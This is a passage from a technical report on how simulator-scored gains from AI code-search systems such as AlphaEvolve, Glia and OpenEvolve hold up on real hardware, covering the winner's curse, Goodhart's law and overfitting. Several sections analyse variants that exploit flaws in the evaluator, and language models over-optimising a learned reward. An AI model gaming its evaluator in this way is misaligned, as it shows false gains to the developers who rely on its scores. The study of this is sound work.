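As with the two cache rules earlier, a simulator's error can change which variant wins only if it differs between variants, and by more than the gap between their simulated results. Suppose a simulator predicts that variant A answers a request in 100 milliseconds and variant B in 110. If it omits 5 milliseconds of delay from both, A is still faster. If it omits 20 milliseconds from A and 2 from B, the real times are 120 and 112, and B is faster. A developer who can show that A's omitted delay exceeds B's by less than 10 milliseconds can therefore trust the choice of A without knowing either real time.

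Song, Nelson and Hong (2015), in *Input Uncertainty and Indifference-Zone Ranking & Selection*, work out what this means for choosing the best of several simulated systems. They consider a simulator whose inputs, such as the time between customers' arrivals, developers have estimated from limited real data. In simplified form, their model is

simulated result for variant i = true performance of i + shared error + error specific to i + random noise

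The shared error cancels in a comparison, and more runs reduce the noise. The specific errors remain because every run uses the same flawed inputs, and reusing random seeds doesn't remove them.

There is therefore a limit to how small a difference the simulator can detect, however much computing time the developers have. Suppose the specific errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. With two variants and unlimited runs, the formula in Song and colleagues' paper implies that the better one must be about 23 milliseconds faster to have a 95% chance of being chosen. With ten variants, the best must be about 34 milliseconds faster than the others, assuming the others are equally fast, and with a hundred, about 43 milliseconds faster. The 95% chance is an average over the samples of real data that the developers might have collected.

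These figures are probably too pessimistic for closely related variants. The model assumes that every pair of variants differs equally in its errors, but a parent and child that differ by one line of code are likely to share most of theirs. The simulator should therefore compare small edits fairly well. It is less reliable when one variant depends on a mechanism that the other doesn't use, as will be the case for many of the most interesting variants.

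Chip designers have long argued about simulator accuracy. Brooks, Bose and Martonosi (2004), in *Power-Performance Simulation*, distinguish absolute accuracy from relative accuracy, and consider the ability to show how performance changes with the design one of a simulator's most important qualities. People usually defend a simulator with poor absolute accuracy by saying that its trends will still be right. Nowatzki, Menon and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Simulators Considered Harmful*, dispute this. They warn, in Hwang and colleagues' summary, that relative trends may be wrong if the simulator's error interacts with the technique being tested.

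In *Simulator Calibration for Accelerator-Rich Architecture Studies*, Asri, Pedram and colleagues consider an inaccurate processor model tolerable in studies that compare versions of a processor, but not in studies that compare a processor with an accelerator, a chip built for one kind of task. For example, suppose a job takes 10 seconds on the processor and 5 on the accelerator, so the accelerator is twice as fast. A simulator that is right about the accelerator but predicts 15 seconds for the processor would make the accelerator look three times as fast.

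The FLASH results give some support to both sides. Most of the simulators predicted trends well if they modelled every effect that was important for the program. But the engineers could not tell which effects those were until they had the hardware. Even the simulators they considered good at predicting speedups could be off by 30% or more, which was often larger than the improvements research papers were reporting.

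### Congestion control over satellites

A more recent comparison comes from computer networks. Congestion control is the set of rules a computer uses to decide how fast to send data. It is especially hard over low-orbit satellites, which move at around 7.5 kilometres per second. A ground terminal must keep switching between them, so the connection's delay and capacity keep changing, and data can be lost even when the network is not busy.

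*Emulation vs Simulation* (Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues, 2026) tested six algorithms. Cubic slows down when data goes missing. BBRv1 and BBRv3 estimate the connection's capacity and delay and set their speed accordingly. SaTCP and LeoCC adapt Cubic and BBRv1, respectively, to satellites. Orca adjusts Cubic's decisions with a neural network trained by trial and error.

The team ran all six in both simulation and emulation. The simulation used OMNeT++ and its networking library, INET, which model every event in software. The emulation ran Linux's real networking code on a single 24-core computer and sent data through artificial links that imitated the delays, losses and satellite switches. The emulation therefore tests the actual code for sending data but can imitate only a few connections at a time, while the simulation can cover a whole constellation.

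INET originally had none of the six algorithms and lacked two supporting mechanisms found in Linux: pacing, which spaces data out evenly, and RACK, which uses elapsed time to detect lost data. Valentine and colleagues added them and measured how the two mechanisms affected BBRv3. They used a connection of 100 megabits per second with a 50-millisecond round trip, then temporarily doubled the capacity, later doubled the delay, and finally introduced 1% random loss. Without pacing, the simulated BBRv3 could not work as intended. With pacing, it behaved more like the Linux version until the losses began, and RACK then narrowed the remaining difference. Some difference persisted, partly because of details such as timer precision and how Linux rounds numbers.

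A missing mechanism like pacing causes an error that depends on the variant. BBR is designed to send at a steady estimated rate, whereas Cubic can work without pacing, so the original INET, which lacked pacing, would probably have put BBR at a disadvantage even if the team had copied both algorithms perfectly.

After these additions, the simulation results agreed fairly well with the emulation results. In one test, the capacity and delay changed every 15 seconds for 300 seconds, with and without random loss. The team ran each algorithm 50 times in emulation, then repeated the schedules in simulation. Each algorithm adapted to the changes about as well in simulation as in emulation, and Orca adapted poorly in both. When two senders shared a connection, most algorithms also divided the capacity with similar fairness in both.

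Orca was the exception, sharing the connection much more fairly in simulation when the two senders had different delays. In a separate test against Cubic, however, its total data rate and delay were similar in both set-ups. A search could therefore have reasonably used the simulator to score Orca on efficiency, but not on fairness.

It is hard to say how much of this disagreement came from the simulator, because Valentine and colleagues had to retrain Orca for the simulation with a different learning method, so the two set-ups ran different neural networks. There is reason to expect good agreement for the other algorithms, since the team used the emulation as a reference while extending the simulator. They mostly compare the results through graphs and describe them as broadly similar, without calculating how often the two set-ups rank a pair of algorithms the same way.

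They also identify an error that would affect any controller that takes time to compute its actions. Simulated time stops while Orca's neural network chooses its next action. A network that took a full second would not be penalized for the delay in simulation, but on a real computer it would be acting on old information. A search using this simulator could keep making the controller larger and slower without lowering its score.

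Repeating the simulation would not reveal such errors, because it gives the same result every time it runs with the same random seed. The emulation is less repeatable because its timing depends on what else the computer is doing, so the team had to run each test several times and report the variation.

The emulation also differs from a real deployment, because no satellite took part in these tests. Satellite companies do not publish how they route data or decide when a terminal should switch satellites, so both set-ups rely on assumptions, and Valentine and colleagues say that neither exactly reproduces a commercial network. If real interruptions last longer than assumed in both set-ups, the simulation and the emulation could agree perfectly and the wrong algorithm could still score best in both.

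## Why does the top-scoring variant tend to perform worse than its score?

A simulator can be right on average, favour no particular kind of design, and still overestimate the variant that wins the search. Among hundreds of variants, some score too high and others too low. The search picks the variant with the highest score, so the winner is more likely to be one that scored too high. This is called the *selection effect*.

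### How much of a high score is real?

Let a variant's score be its simulated gain over the current program, in percentage points, and write it as

s = t + e

where t is the true gain on the real system and e is the error. The error includes everything that separates the two: the simulator's mistakes, chance events in the simulated runs, and differences between the recorded workload and the future one. Assume that t and e are independent, that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, and that both have a standard deviation of 2 points.

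Take a variant that scored 8. Because the two parts have the same spread, a gain of 6 with an error of 2 is exactly as likely as a gain of 2 with an error of 6. On average, each part therefore contributes 4. When the spreads differ, the rule is

expected t, given s = s × var(t) / (var(t) + var(e))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. To derive it, look for the number b that makes the remainder t − bs uncorrelated with s. Their covariance is var(t) − b(var(t) + var(e)), which is zero when b equals the fraction in the formula. For normal variables, zero correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever the score, and bs is the expected true gain.

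In this example, a variant's expected true gain is 1/2 of its score. The same rule applies to low scores, so a variant that scored −8 has an expected true loss of only 4. The fraction would be 4/5 if the errors had a standard deviation of 1 point, and 1/5 if they had one of 4. The errors average out over all variants, so a developer who checked the simulator on a random sample of them would find no bias. The bias appears because developers consider only the high scorers for deployment.

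### Why more search can still help

The scores in this example have a standard deviation of √(4 + 4), or about 2.83 points. On average, the highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.24. The top-scoring variant therefore averages a score of about 7.1 and a true gain of about 3.5 when there are 100 variants, and a score of about 9.2 and a true gain of about 4.6 when there are 1,000.

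The overestimate grows from 3.5 points to 4.6, but the true gain also grows, so a developer who stopped searching because of the widening gap would lose a point of real improvement. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, helps to explain this by distinguishing the overestimate of the chosen option's value from *regret*, the loss from not choosing the best option. In the example, the truly best of the 1,000 variants gains about 6.5 points, so choosing by score leads to a regret of about 1.9 points. Developers care about regret when they pick a variant, but they also need a realistic estimate of its gain to decide whether it is worth deploying.

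With a more accurate simulator, the top-scoring variant would have a lower score but a larger real gain. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 2, the best of 100 variants would score 5.6 and have a real gain of 4.5, almost as much as from testing 1,000 variants with the original simulator. If the error is all random noise, running each variant four times as often would halve it, which takes less compute than testing ten times as many variants.

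*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its best-known name and showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value should be expected to fall short of that estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the expected shortfall is 0.85. It shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 and the best option is picked 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, it is 0.07 and the best option is picked 98% of the time. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in its simulation model, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

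When the variants are equally good, the gap between the winner's score and its real performance is largest, but it makes no difference which one is picked. The late stages of a code search can resemble this case if many of the leading variants differ only in a few tuned numbers.

The winner's curse also affects real measurements. Companies often run A/B tests, which give a change to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that A/B tests at Meta often overestimate the effects of changes selected for launch, especially when the tests are too small to measure those effects precisely. A search that scores variants on real hardware will have the same problem if its measurements are noisy.

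### Rare, very large errors

Assuming that errors in the score are normally distributed can understate how often large errors occur. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a normal distribution would produce an error above 10 points about once in 3.5 million variants. Such errors can be far more common in code search, because a variant that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can gain as many points as the flaw allows.

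Suppose that 1 variant in 500 contains an exploit that always puts it in first place, and that its true gain is zero. The winner is then worth something only if none of the n variants has the exploit:

expected true gain of the winner = (499/500)^n × expected true gain of the best ordinary variant

| Variants | Top score, no exploits | True gain, no exploits | Chance of at least one exploit | True gain, exploits possible |
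|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 18% | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 86% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 10.9 | 5.4 | nearly 100% | 0.0 |

When variants can exploit the simulator, the winner's expected true gain peaks at around 80 variants and then falls, while the top score keeps rising. If the exploit made the real system 10 points worse, the winner of 100 variants would still gain 1.1 points on average, but the winner of 1,000 would lose 8.

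When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that error alone seldom produces a record score. About 2% of variants have an error above 4 points, but only about 1 in 30,000 has one above 8. A record score therefore usually reflects both luck and a real improvement, so selecting for the score still selects for improvement. But a variant that exploits the simulator can get the top score without any real improvement. Further search mainly raises the chance of finding such a variant, and once one is present, the quality of the others has no effect on the result.

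### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The search turns the simulator score into a target, and the two calculations above correspond to a mild and a severe form of the law.

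*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same equation, in which the measure equals the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero as the selection narrows, but extremely slowly. In the example with equal spreads, the correlation is 0.71 over all variants, about 0.30 among the top 1% and about 0.25 among the top 0.1%. So a simulator that ranks a broad mix of designs well may be much worse at ranking the best-scoring ones, though choosing the top scorer is still better than choosing at random.

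If the goal has a ceiling and large errors are somewhat more common than under a normal distribution, the true gain can stop rising while the score keeps climbing. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this *weak* Goodhart. The *strong* form occurs when the errors follow a power law, in which very large values are rare but not extremely rare, and the errors have a thicker tail than the goal. Among the top scorers, a higher score then goes with a lower true value, so more selection makes the chosen variant worse.

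For such heavy-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and keeping only the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. A search that deploys the best of 1,000 variants keeps the top 0.1%. With normal errors, however, a correlation of only 0.71 was enough for more search to keep helping. A high correlation between simulated and real performance therefore gives developers little assurance unless they also know how often the simulator makes very large errors.

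*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reaches a similar result for language models trained to maximise a learned reward. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. If the extreme one is the error in the reward, optimising the reward often ends up no better than not optimising at all. The exploit calculation gives the same result, because randomly chosen variants would also average a true gain of zero.

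A simulator's errors may depend on the true gain. For example, a design that works by reducing congestion may have an unusually large error in a simulator that handles congestion badly. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if both have light tails, meaning that extreme values are very rare. They also give an example of over-optimisation with heavy-tailed errors. The frequency of extreme errors thus seems to matter more than whether the errors are independent of the true gain.

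### What the simple model leaves out

Both calculations treat each variant as an independent draw. Some evidence supports this simplification. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) repeatedly gave a language model the same prompt, without any earlier programs, and kept the best result. This matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems with the same $20 budget, and beat it on eight of ten programming-contest problems with 50 programs each. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) also finds, from the logs of existing runs, that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search at a fraction of the cost.

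The model is less realistic in treating errors as independent, because related variants share some of them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a set of test questions. The selection step is the same as in code search, although the instructions are text. When they compared several rewrites with the instruction then in use, roughly half of the error variance was common to all the rewrites. If half of the error variance in the example above were shared, the best of 100 variants would truly gain 4.1 points instead of 3.5, because the shared half would not affect the ranking.

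Scoring errors that all the variants share still distort comparisons with anything outside the group. In an early attempt by Dwivedula and colleagues, all fifty evolved cache rules under-reported the memory they used. This kind of error may have little influence on which evolved rule wins, but it makes all the evolved rules look better than the human-designed ones, which reported their memory use correctly.

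Variants also inherit errors from their parents. If a program with an exploit ranks first in the earlier example of ten programs drawn by rank, about a third of new variants start from code that contains the exploit, and many will keep it. A new variant is then far more likely than 1 in 500 to have the exploit, so the table understates the risk after the first one appears. The simple model also leaves out the inheritance of real improvements, which is the reason for evolving programs.

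If the children do not inherit the parent's error, the loop can reject real improvements. Suppose an instruction owes 5 points of its score to luck on a small set of questions. A rewrite that is truly 3 points better but has no such luck will score 2 points lower, and the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. When a loop reused 16 questions, the measured gains of rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 predicted for fresh questions. That fits lock-in, since a rewrite has to make up for the old instruction's luck before it can show a gain, but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause. In one setting, they drew new questions for every round, and the final result did not improve.

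The example also assumes that true gains average zero, which is too optimistic. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first improved on the instruction they would replace. If every true gain in the example were 3 points lower, the top-scoring of 100 variants would have a measured gain of 4.1 points but a true gain of only 0.5. With errors of 2 points, even a change that makes the program 2 points worse will appear to improve it 16% of the time, by about 1 point on average. A search loop can therefore record a series of small gains while the program gets worse.

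Finally, the simple model gives every variant the same spread of errors, although a simulator is likely to be less accurate for unusual designs. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for ordinary variants and 4 points for unusual ones, with the same spread of true gains as before. An unusual variant is then about 200 times as likely as an ordinary one to score above 8. But a score of exactly 8 implies an expected true gain of 6.4 for the ordinary variant and only 1.6 for the unusual one. Unless the search corrects for this, it will tend to fill the top places with the variants whose scores are least accurate.

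### Overfitting to the search workloads

A variant's score can also be too high because the variant suits the particular workloads used in the search. The error is then the difference between its performance on those workloads and its average performance on all the workloads it will meet. This is called overfitting in machine learning. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it directly to the optimizer's curse, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat it as a case of Goodhart's law. Overfitting can occur even when the simulator has no flaws, and it also affects searches that measure real performance.

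Gideoni and colleagues found both noise and overfitting in searches for *scaffolds*, programs that make a series of calls to a language model to answer a question. The searches selected scaffolds by their accuracy in three attempts at a 2024 mathematics competition, and the researchers then tested the selected scaffolds on the 2025 competition. Accuracy fell by more than 10% for every search method, but by only about 5% for a hand-designed scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but the hand-designed scaffold was tested on them too, so the additional drop for the search methods is probably due to selection.

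They then ran the winners ten times on each competition. Accuracy on the same 2024 questions was lower than the searches had reported, so part of the original advantage was luck in the three attempts. On the 2025 questions, every scaffold picked by the usual procedure did worse than the simple majority vote.

Larger test sets bring scores closer to real performance, though they don't always lead to better programs. In Hu and Tang's main experiment, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 unseen questions when the loop used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above it when the loop used 256. They also evolved instructions with GEPA, the open system that keeps a Pareto frontier. With 16 validation questions, GEPA's scores improved by 38.8 points on a question-sorting task, while the real improvement was 19.2. On a task with banking queries, its scores improved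 by 18.8 points, while the real improvement was 1.2.

With 256 validation questions, GEPA's reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points. But the real gains were no larger than with the smaller validation set, even after a longer run. In that run, GEPA built a pool of 91 programs with the smaller set and only 9 with the larger one. More search seems to have made up for noisier scores, much as in the calculation with normal errors. The larger set helped in some of Hu and Tang's other experiments, so the best balance between more search and more accurate scores depends on the task.

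Pelleriti and colleagues compared public and private test scores for evolved code, using programming contests that have both. They took the programs that set new public records during 30 of the runs and scored them on the private tests. Two of the four search systems overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 contest rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though their public score had risen. These results are among the more extreme, but they show that private test performance can fall sharply while the public score rises.

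The top-scoring variant may overfit to the workload used to score it. In *LLM-Powered Code Analysis and Optimization for Gaussian Splatting Kernels*, Hu and Zhou (2025) used OpenEvolve to speed up a program that draws 3D scenes on a GPU. Each evaluation took more than ten minutes, so they scored variants on one image of a room. The best variant was 68% faster than the original during the search, but only 38% faster on average across scenes from two collections. They name overfitting to the input as a possible cause.

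The 68% was a measured speedup on a real GPU, so the variant may have been that fast at drawing the room. Someone who only drew that room could get the full speedup. The variant was still worth having for general use, because it was about as fast as Hu and Zhou's best hand-written version, which averaged a 39% speedup, and well ahead of another evolved version, which averaged 16%.

The winner was at least 30% faster than the original program on three other GPU models. In this case, the speedup measured in the search shrank much more on new scenes than on new hardware. However, the three GPUs came from the same manufacturer as the one used in the search, and a less similar machine might have changed the result more.

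## How well have simulator gains held up in deployed computer systems?

The most direct way to check a simulated gain is to deploy the winning program and measure how much of the gain remains. Google did this with a program that AlphaEvolve wrote for its data centres. A few research groups have run their winning programs on a small number of real machines, but many published gains have been measured only in simulation.

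### Google's data-centre scheduler

Borg, the software that manages Google's data centres, chooses a machine for each waiting job. A poor choice can strand resources. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits on it and those processors are wasted. Borg scores the machines for each job and picks the one with the highest score, though it also takes other objectives into account. AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the scoring function, starting from the one Google already used.

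The winning function is short enough to work through by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The terms m/c and c/m add up to at least 2, reaching that minimum when c and m are equal. The function therefore ranks machines higher if the job would use up their processors and memory in the same proportion. The terms c and m raise the ranking of machines with more room.

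Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 8 free processors and 16 free gigabytes, both shares are 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 16 free processors and 10 free gigabytes, the shares are 0.25 and 0.8 and the score is −4.56. Borg would choose the first machine because its score is higher. Placing the job on the second would leave 12 processors and only 2 gigabytes free, which few jobs could use.

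Novikov and colleagues ran the search on a simulator fed with historical snapshots, then tested the best function it found on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It beat the function then in production, so Google rolled it out to the whole fleet. Measurements there showed that it recovered, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded. In May 2025, they wrote that it had been in production for over a year.

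This is the strongest evidence of any case here, because the 0.7% is Google's own measurement of the quantity it wanted to improve, taken on its live workload across its entire fleet. However, the white paper leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the simulator. Novikov and colleagues write that the fleet measurements confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't give the simulated figure, which could have been 0.5% or 2%. They also don't give the simulator's usual error or say whether other variants looked good in simulation and then failed a trial.

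The white paper also doesn't explain how Google separated the function's effect from other changes, which matters because the improvement is so small. If the mix of jobs shifted after the rollout, stranded capacity could have risen or fallen by 0.7% anyway, and a simple before-and-after comparison couldn't separate that change from the function's effect. Running the old and new functions at the same time on different groups of machines would solve this problem, and Google may well have done so.

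The scheduler was also unusually easy to simulate. Checking whether a job fits on a machine mostly means adding and subtracting processors and memory. The simulator does not need to predict network delays, or how fast a program runs when another program shares its cache. Many of its errors probably affected the old and new functions about equally. The scheduler's success is therefore weak evidence about simulators that have to predict timing.

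Two of AlphaEvolve's other projects at Google show how a gain in one component can shrink by the time it reaches the whole system, even when no simulator is involved. AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication routine, which Google scored on real chips, 23% faster on average, but this cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. These figures are consistent if the routine accounts for about a twentieth of training time. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming chip. Software used later in the design process independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have had it anyway.

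### A request router on four GPUs

*Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) took a design from a simulator to real machines with nearly the same set-up. Glia uses two language-model agents. One proposes designs, runs experiments and reads the simulator's detailed output to work out why a design is slow. The other asks questions when progress stalls. This process is closer to how an engineer works than to evolution, and it needs fewer simulations. But Glia still judges designs by simulated performance, so its best designs also need testing on real hardware to see whether their gains hold up.

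The task was to route users' requests among four GPUs, each running a copy of the same language model. A standard rule sends each request to the GPU with the shortest queue. In the Vidur simulator, Glia found that about 26% of requests were dropped partway through and restarted. A GPU stores more data with every word the model writes, and the length of an answer isn't known when the request is routed. When a GPU ran out of memory, it dropped its newest request and lost the work already done on it.

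Glia's solution held requests back until a GPU had memory to spare, then sent those with the shortest prompts first. In the run that Hamadanian and colleagues describe, mean response time fell from 40 seconds to under 23, and queueing time fell from 20 seconds to 3. Across their simulated comparisons, Glia's best router cut mean response time by a factor of 2.2 relative to the shortest-queue rule.

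They then built the design into an open-source router and ran it on four real GPUs of the type they had simulated, with the same language model and request rate (7.5 per second). The new router reduced *slowdown* by a factor of more than 4.5. Slowdown is a request's response time divided by the time it would take on an otherwise idle system.

If Hamadanian and colleagues averaged slowdown over requests, the simulated gain of 2.2 and the real gain of 4.5 may describe much the same improvement. Suppose two requests would need 1 second and 50 seconds on an idle system, and the new router cuts each one's wait from 20 seconds to 3. The mean response time falls from 45.5 seconds to 28.5, a factor of 1.6. The slowdowns fall from 21 and 1.4 to 4 and 1.06, which lowers their average by a factor of 4.4. Short requests dominate the average slowdown because a wait of even a few seconds multiplies their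 response time.

The reported trends on the real GPUs resembled those in the simulation, "though the numbers aren't identical". The new router also beat every baseline on the real machines, so Vidur, the simulator, had correctly identified the best one. But this test compared a small set of quite different routers, so it doesn't show that Vidur could correctly rank the many similar variants that a search produces in its late stages.

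Glia's other gains have been measured only in simulation. It found a better order for processing requests within each GPU, which cut delay by a further 25%. It also designed a program that adds and removes GPUs as demand changes, which saved 13% of GPU time. All three designs combined saved 40%. The 25% figure most needs a test on a real system. That design sorts requests by prompt length, which changes which conversations are processed together. Vidur, as described earlier, uses the total length of those conversations instead of their individual lengths, so it may misjudge the effect of sorting.

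### A database that corrected its simulator

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, is too slow to evaluate variants in most searches. Cheng, Ng and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI-Driven Research for Databases* that testing one change to how it manages memory takes more than an hour: 3 minutes to rebuild the program, 30 to load the data and 30 to run the queries. At that rate, testing hundreds of variants would take weeks.

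One study searched for a better rule for choosing which pages of data to drop from memory, and tried to improve the simulator during the search. In each of five rounds, an outer program used a language model to alter the simulator, and OpenEvolve then ran 50 iterations in it. The best rules were run in PostgreSQL itself, and the measurements guided the next changes to the simulator.

The early simulators were wrong in different ways. One closely copied PostgreSQL's memory manager, which does not track how far each running query has read through a table. The best published rule, PBM-Sampling, depends on that information, so the search could not find a similar rule. Other versions let a rule inspect every page in memory before choosing one to drop, which is unrealistic in a working database. Counting only how often a requested page was in memory was also too crude, because dropping a modified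 page means first writing it to disk, which takes about 200 microseconds, compared with about 20 to read a page in sequence.

In PostgreSQL, the final rule's hit rate was up to 19.8% higher than the best existing rule's, and its disk traffic was up to 11.4% lower. Cheng and colleagues measured both on TPC-H, a standard benchmark of complex analytical queries, but do not report how much faster the queries ran. They also do not give the rule's simulated score, so the size of the simulation gap is unknown.

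Some of the final gain may be a selection effect, because the search used some of the benchmark's queries and the outer program compared simulators by how well their best rules did in PostgreSQL. The effect is probably small, since the search tested far fewer rules in PostgreSQL than in the simulator.

In a second project from the same paper, a predicted gain failed to appear. An index is a lookup table that lets a database find rows without reading everything, and an index adviser is a program that decides which indexes are worth their storage space. Researchers usually score advisers with the database's own estimate of the work a query will need. The database makes this estimate without running the query, so the estimate is in effect a very simple simulator.

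On TPC-H, the adviser DB2Advis reduced the estimated cost by 49.7%, compared with 42.6% for another adviser, Extend. But when Cheng and colleagues ran the queries, they were 7.8% slower with DB2Advis's choices than with Extend's. The estimates were calculated as if every page were read from disk, although many were already in memory, and they were often wrong about how many rows a query would produce when it combined several tables.

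Cheng and colleagues first evolved advisers using estimated cost as the fitness score, but the improvements did not carry over to real queries. When they switched to measured running time, the resulting adviser was 6.3% faster than the best existing one on TPC-DS, the benchmark used in the search, and 5.8% faster on TPC-H, which the search did not use. Its estimated cost reduction on TPC-DS was about 9 percentage points smaller, so a search scored on estimated cost would probably have discarded it.

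Timings on the real database often varied more between runs of the same adviser than between different advisers, because the contents of memory and background tasks kept changing. Taking the median of several runs did not solve this. The outer program eventually warmed up and timed each query separately, always in the same order. This makes comparisons more reliable, but makes the test less like a busy database, where queries compete for memory.

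Another of the paper's headline gains comes from real measurements, but its size depends on how they are summarised. A program that rewrites queries into faster equivalents cut the average running time on TPC-H from 47.56 seconds to 8.78, a factor of 5.4, but the median fell only from 5.47 seconds to 4.76, or 13%. Most of the average gain came from a minority of extremely slow queries, some of which had taken 300 seconds or more.

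| Program | Simulated or estimated result | Result on the real system | Real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's function for Borg | Better than the old function, no figure given | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google's whole fleet |
| Glia's request router | Mean response time cut by a factor of 2.2 | Slowdown cut by a factor of over 4.5 | Four GPUs |
| Evolved memory rule for PostgreSQL | Not given | Hit rate up to 19.8% higher, disk traffic up to 11.4% lower | Test servers |
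| DB2Advis, compared with Extend | 49.7% of estimated cost saved, against 42.6% | Queries 7.8% slower | Test servers |

Only the comparison of the two index advisers has enough published numbers to show that a ranking reversed, and neither adviser came from a code search. Published results show that the winning evolved programs were better than existing programs on real machines, but not how accurately the simulators predicted the improvement.

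### Gains without a real-system trial

Dwivedula and colleagues report three main results for Vulcan. In simulation, its scheduler for interruptible cloud machines achieved savings up to 4.9 times as high, and its caching work cut cache misses by up to half. Its memory-management rules improved application performance by up to 14%. The search for those rules ran real programs, but on a machine that only imitated the slow memory they were meant for.

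All three figures are also the best results from a range of settings, so a typical user should expect smaller gains. The cache figure leaves out the evolved rules' longer running time, so a real cache would answer requests faster only if the rules save more time by avoiding misses than they add by running longer.

The Berkeley group behind ADRS has the broadest set of results. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng and colleagues tested three search programs (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve), each with two language models, on ten systems problems. They ran each of the six program-model pairs three times per problem. The table compares the best human-designed solution with the highest-performing pair, averaged over its three runs. Units differ by problem.

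| Task | Human-designed | Best search average | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing faulty network readings | 0.822 | 0.954 | higher |
| Cheap data transfer between clouds | 626 | 690 | lower |
| Balancing a language model's sub-networks | 0.127 | 0.134 | higher |
| Placing models on GPUs | 21.9 | 26.3 | higher |
| Reordering tables for a language model | 0.692 | 0.729 | higher |
| Ordering database transactions | 2,725 | 4,239 | higher |
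| Interruptible machines, one region | 101.7 | 95.7 | lower |
| Interruptible machines, several regions | 92.3 | 79.5 | lower |
| Coordinating several AI agents | 0.380 | 0.333 | higher |
| Congestion control in a data centre | 69.0 | 115.2 | higher |

The search did better on eight of the ten tasks, usually within a few hours and for less than $30. That is impressive, but somewhat inflated by picking the best of six combinations. On the one-region scheduling task, for example, only GEPA's two combinations beat the human design, and the other four did worse.

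Reported gains for the same task also vary. Cheng and colleagues give the scheduler's average improvement as 6% in one place and 7% in another, and its best result on a single recording of machine availability as 35% or 16%. The average matters most for deciding whether to adopt the scheduler.

Even the 6% may overstate the improvement on unseen data, because the final score covers the full set of recordings, apparently including the 30% used in the search. For example, an improvement of 8% on those recordings and 5% on the others would give about 6% overall.

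### Are systems problems easy to verify?

Cheng and colleagues use these results to support their claim that system performance problems come with reliable verifiers. They give four reasons in their SIGOPS article. Speed and cost are objective measures. Optimisations rarely change what a system does, so their correctness is usually easy to check, for example by confirming that a new load balancer still assigns every task. The evolved code tends to be short enough for a person to read. Simulation also uses few enough resources to test thousands of candidates before choosing one to deploy.

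Each reason is plausible on its own, but the goal is to improve the real system's performance, and a simulator tests only a model of that system. The ten case studies provide little evidence of how often simulator scores agree with real performance.

Cheng and colleagues describe the simulator in some detail for four of the tasks. Both cloud-scheduling tasks used an existing simulator of machine availability or an extension of it. The load balancer ran in a 168-line simulator, and the table-reordering task used one of about 200 lines. The reported improvements in all four tasks come from the simulators. The summary of the ten tasks lists no measurement from a system in everyday use.

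Even so, parts of these scores are real measurements. The evolved load balancer, for instance, assigned the sub-networks about 18 milliseconds faster than the unpublished company version. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how much faster the language model then served its users. If a service paused once a minute to reassign its sub-networks, saving 18 milliseconds each time would free 0.03% of its time. A service that rebalanced many times a second would gain far more.

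In *Is Systems Research Really Just About Making Numbers Bigger?*, Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on databases at Amazon Web Services, raises this kind of question about the first ADRS paper. But he agrees "100%, enthusiastically" that AI will be most effective where reliable verifiers exist, and he expects much of the next decade's progress to come from building verifiers where there are none today.

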